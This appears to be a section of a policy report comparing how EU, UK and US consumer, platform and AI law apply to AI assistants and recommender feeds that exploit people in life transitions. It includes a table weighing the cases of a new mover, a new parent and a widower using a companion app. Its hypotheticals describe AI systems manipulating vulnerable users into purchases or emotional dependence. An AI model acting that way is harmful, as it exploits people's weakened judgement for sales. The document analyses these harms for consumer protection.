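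The requirement of significant harm excludes most shopping. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it is more likely to count if it is severe, lasting or hard to reverse. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* lists designs that manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments" among the banned practices. Manipulating a family into buying a $2,000 cot it cannot afford might qualify. A change in taste is not a listed harm, so a lasting taste for expensive brands would count only through what it costs the family.

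In applying the ban on exploiting vulnerability, the European Commission interprets a "specific" social or economic situation as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, not something particular to one person. Under its guidelines, a temporary state such as unemployment can count, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. The ban may therefore protect someone who has just lost a job but not someone who has just lost a partner.

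Nyhan and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for defining vulnerability by the user's characteristics rather than by the system's design. In their example, dieting videos that are harmless to most viewers may hurt someone with an eating disorder when a feed shows them repeatedly. The final Act added social and economic situations to the draft's list of vulnerabilities, but it still protects people as members of groups.

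### Consumer law and platform law in the EU

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is older than any of these systems but fits timed influence better. It bans aggressive practices, including undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists the factors courts and authorities should consider, starting with timing. Another is whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

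As the European Commission explains in its AI guidelines, it is enough under the directive that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. No one has to show significant harm, or even that a purchase changed. An audit like the furniture group's would therefore be more useful in a consumer case than in one under the AI Act, which would also need evidence of harm.

Article 9 mentions only misfortunes "of which the trader is aware". A shop is aware of a bereavement if its staff read that a customer's husband has died, but this is much less clear if its software has only connected certain searches with a higher rate of sales. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive describes a trader who evidently is aware, having worked out that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their life and timed emotional advertisements to match. Where software has only learned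 a pattern, an authority might do better to rely on the directive's general ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence, which does not mention awareness.

The Digital Services Act regulates platforms such as social networks and online marketplaces. It bans them from targeting advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data, including health, religion or sexual orientation, and from showing profiled advertisements to children. The largest platforms must also offer a version of their recommender that does not use profiling. A diagnosis is health data and a pregnancy very probably is too, but a new address is not. The rules also fit a private conversation with an assistant less well than a public feed.

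EU law usually lets online buyers cancel a purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, whatever the buyer's or seller's state of mind. A tired parent who buys a cot at three in the morning can return it, but may still be just as tired when the 14 days end.

### Britain and the United States

Guidance published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in 2021 names life events as one of four drivers of customer vulnerability, alongside health, low resilience to shocks and low capability. Its examples of life events include bereavement, relationship breakdown, retirement, a sudden loss of income and new caring responsibilities. Firms must consider vulnerable customers' needs when they design products and communicate with them, and since 2023 a broader duty has required firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. An insurer that trained an assistant on sales without checking how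 it treats widows would risk breaching that duty.

The guidance covers only financial firms. For other traders, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lists "the circumstances they are in" as a reason consumers may be vulnerable, alongside age, health and credulity. That wording could cover almost any life transition, but only if the trader could foresee the vulnerability.

The United States has no general federal rule about life events. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Its 1980 policy statement on unfairness mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers and gives the example of fraudulent cures sold to people with cancer. The FTC can also act against deception, which would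 cover a false claim that a cot stops babies crying.

Some narrower American rules protect people at a particular moment without requiring proof that anyone exploited them. The FTC's Funeral Rule requires funeral homes to give customers itemised prices and let them buy only the items they want. Its cooling-off rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their home, but does not cover online purchases. Such rules are easy to enforce. For example, an inspector can check a funeral home's compliance by asking for its price list.

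### A mover, a parent and a widower

A new invented case and two earlier ones show how far these rules extend. In the new case, a broadband company's assistant presses a man to sign a two-year contract in the week after he moves house. The earlier cases are the parent shown a cot at three in the morning and the widower with the companion app.

| Rule | New mover | New parent | Widower |
|---|---|---|---|
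| AI Act, exploiting a vulnerability | No | Only if her age, a disability or poverty is the weakness used | Only if his age, a disability or poverty is the weakness used |
| AI Act, manipulation | Very unlikely, since the harm is small | Unlikely for one purchase | Possible, if the app makes him seriously dependent |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 9 | Weak case, since a move is seldom a misfortune | Arguable, if exhaustion impairs her judgement and the seller knows | Strong case, if the company knows of his loss |
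| Digital Services Act, sensitive data | No | Only if the profile uses health data | Only if the profile uses health data |
| FCA guidance, for financial products only | Not among the examples | Perhaps, as a caring responsibility | Yes |
| FTC, unfair practices | Unlikely | Unlikely if she can return the cot | Possible, if the injury is substantial |

Among users going through a life transition, a widower has the best claim against the provider of a companion app. The European Commission's AI guidelines describe a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may cause them serious psychological harm. They also accept that a provider may be unable to foresee a user's depression when it results from personal events the provider knows nothing about. That defence would not help a company whose app had discussed his spouse's funeral with him.

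The parent's case depends on facts that only the company has, such as whether anyone there knew why the advertisement sold so well at night. A regulator could ask for the company's records, but the parent could not. If the feed learned the pattern from late-night use and purchases, without health data or a human decision, most of these rules would not clearly apply.

The law gives people who move almost no protection unless the assistant misleads them, even though the evidence of loosened habits is strongest for this group. There is some reason for this, since the law protects people whose judgement is impaired, and someone with no usual broadband company can still judge an offer perfectly well. But if a system could use a person's first weeks in a new town to give them a taste that lasted twenty years, none of these rules would treat the new taste as an injury.

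The EU is preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could change this. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, has promised to propose it before the end of 2026 (Privacy Laws & Business, *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Goodwin (2025) expected that it could enter into force by late 2027, after the Parliament and the member states had debated it. Ideas from the public consultation included a ban on using personalised advertising and pricing to target vulnerable people, according to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026). Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies replied that existing EU law already deals with these harms (Goutbeek, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, 2025).

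How much such a ban would help people in transition depends on how lawmakers define vulnerability. A list of vulnerable groups would leave out people who have just moved and probably new parents. A definition based on circumstances would include them, but it would also include nearly everyone at some point, and a ban on targeting them could stop a bus company from offering newcomers a free pass. Lawmakers could avoid this by banning companies from exploiting a person's weakened judgement, rather than from targeting people because of a life event. To enforce that rule, regulators would need companies' records of when their offers sell, who buys, and how many buyers return the goods.
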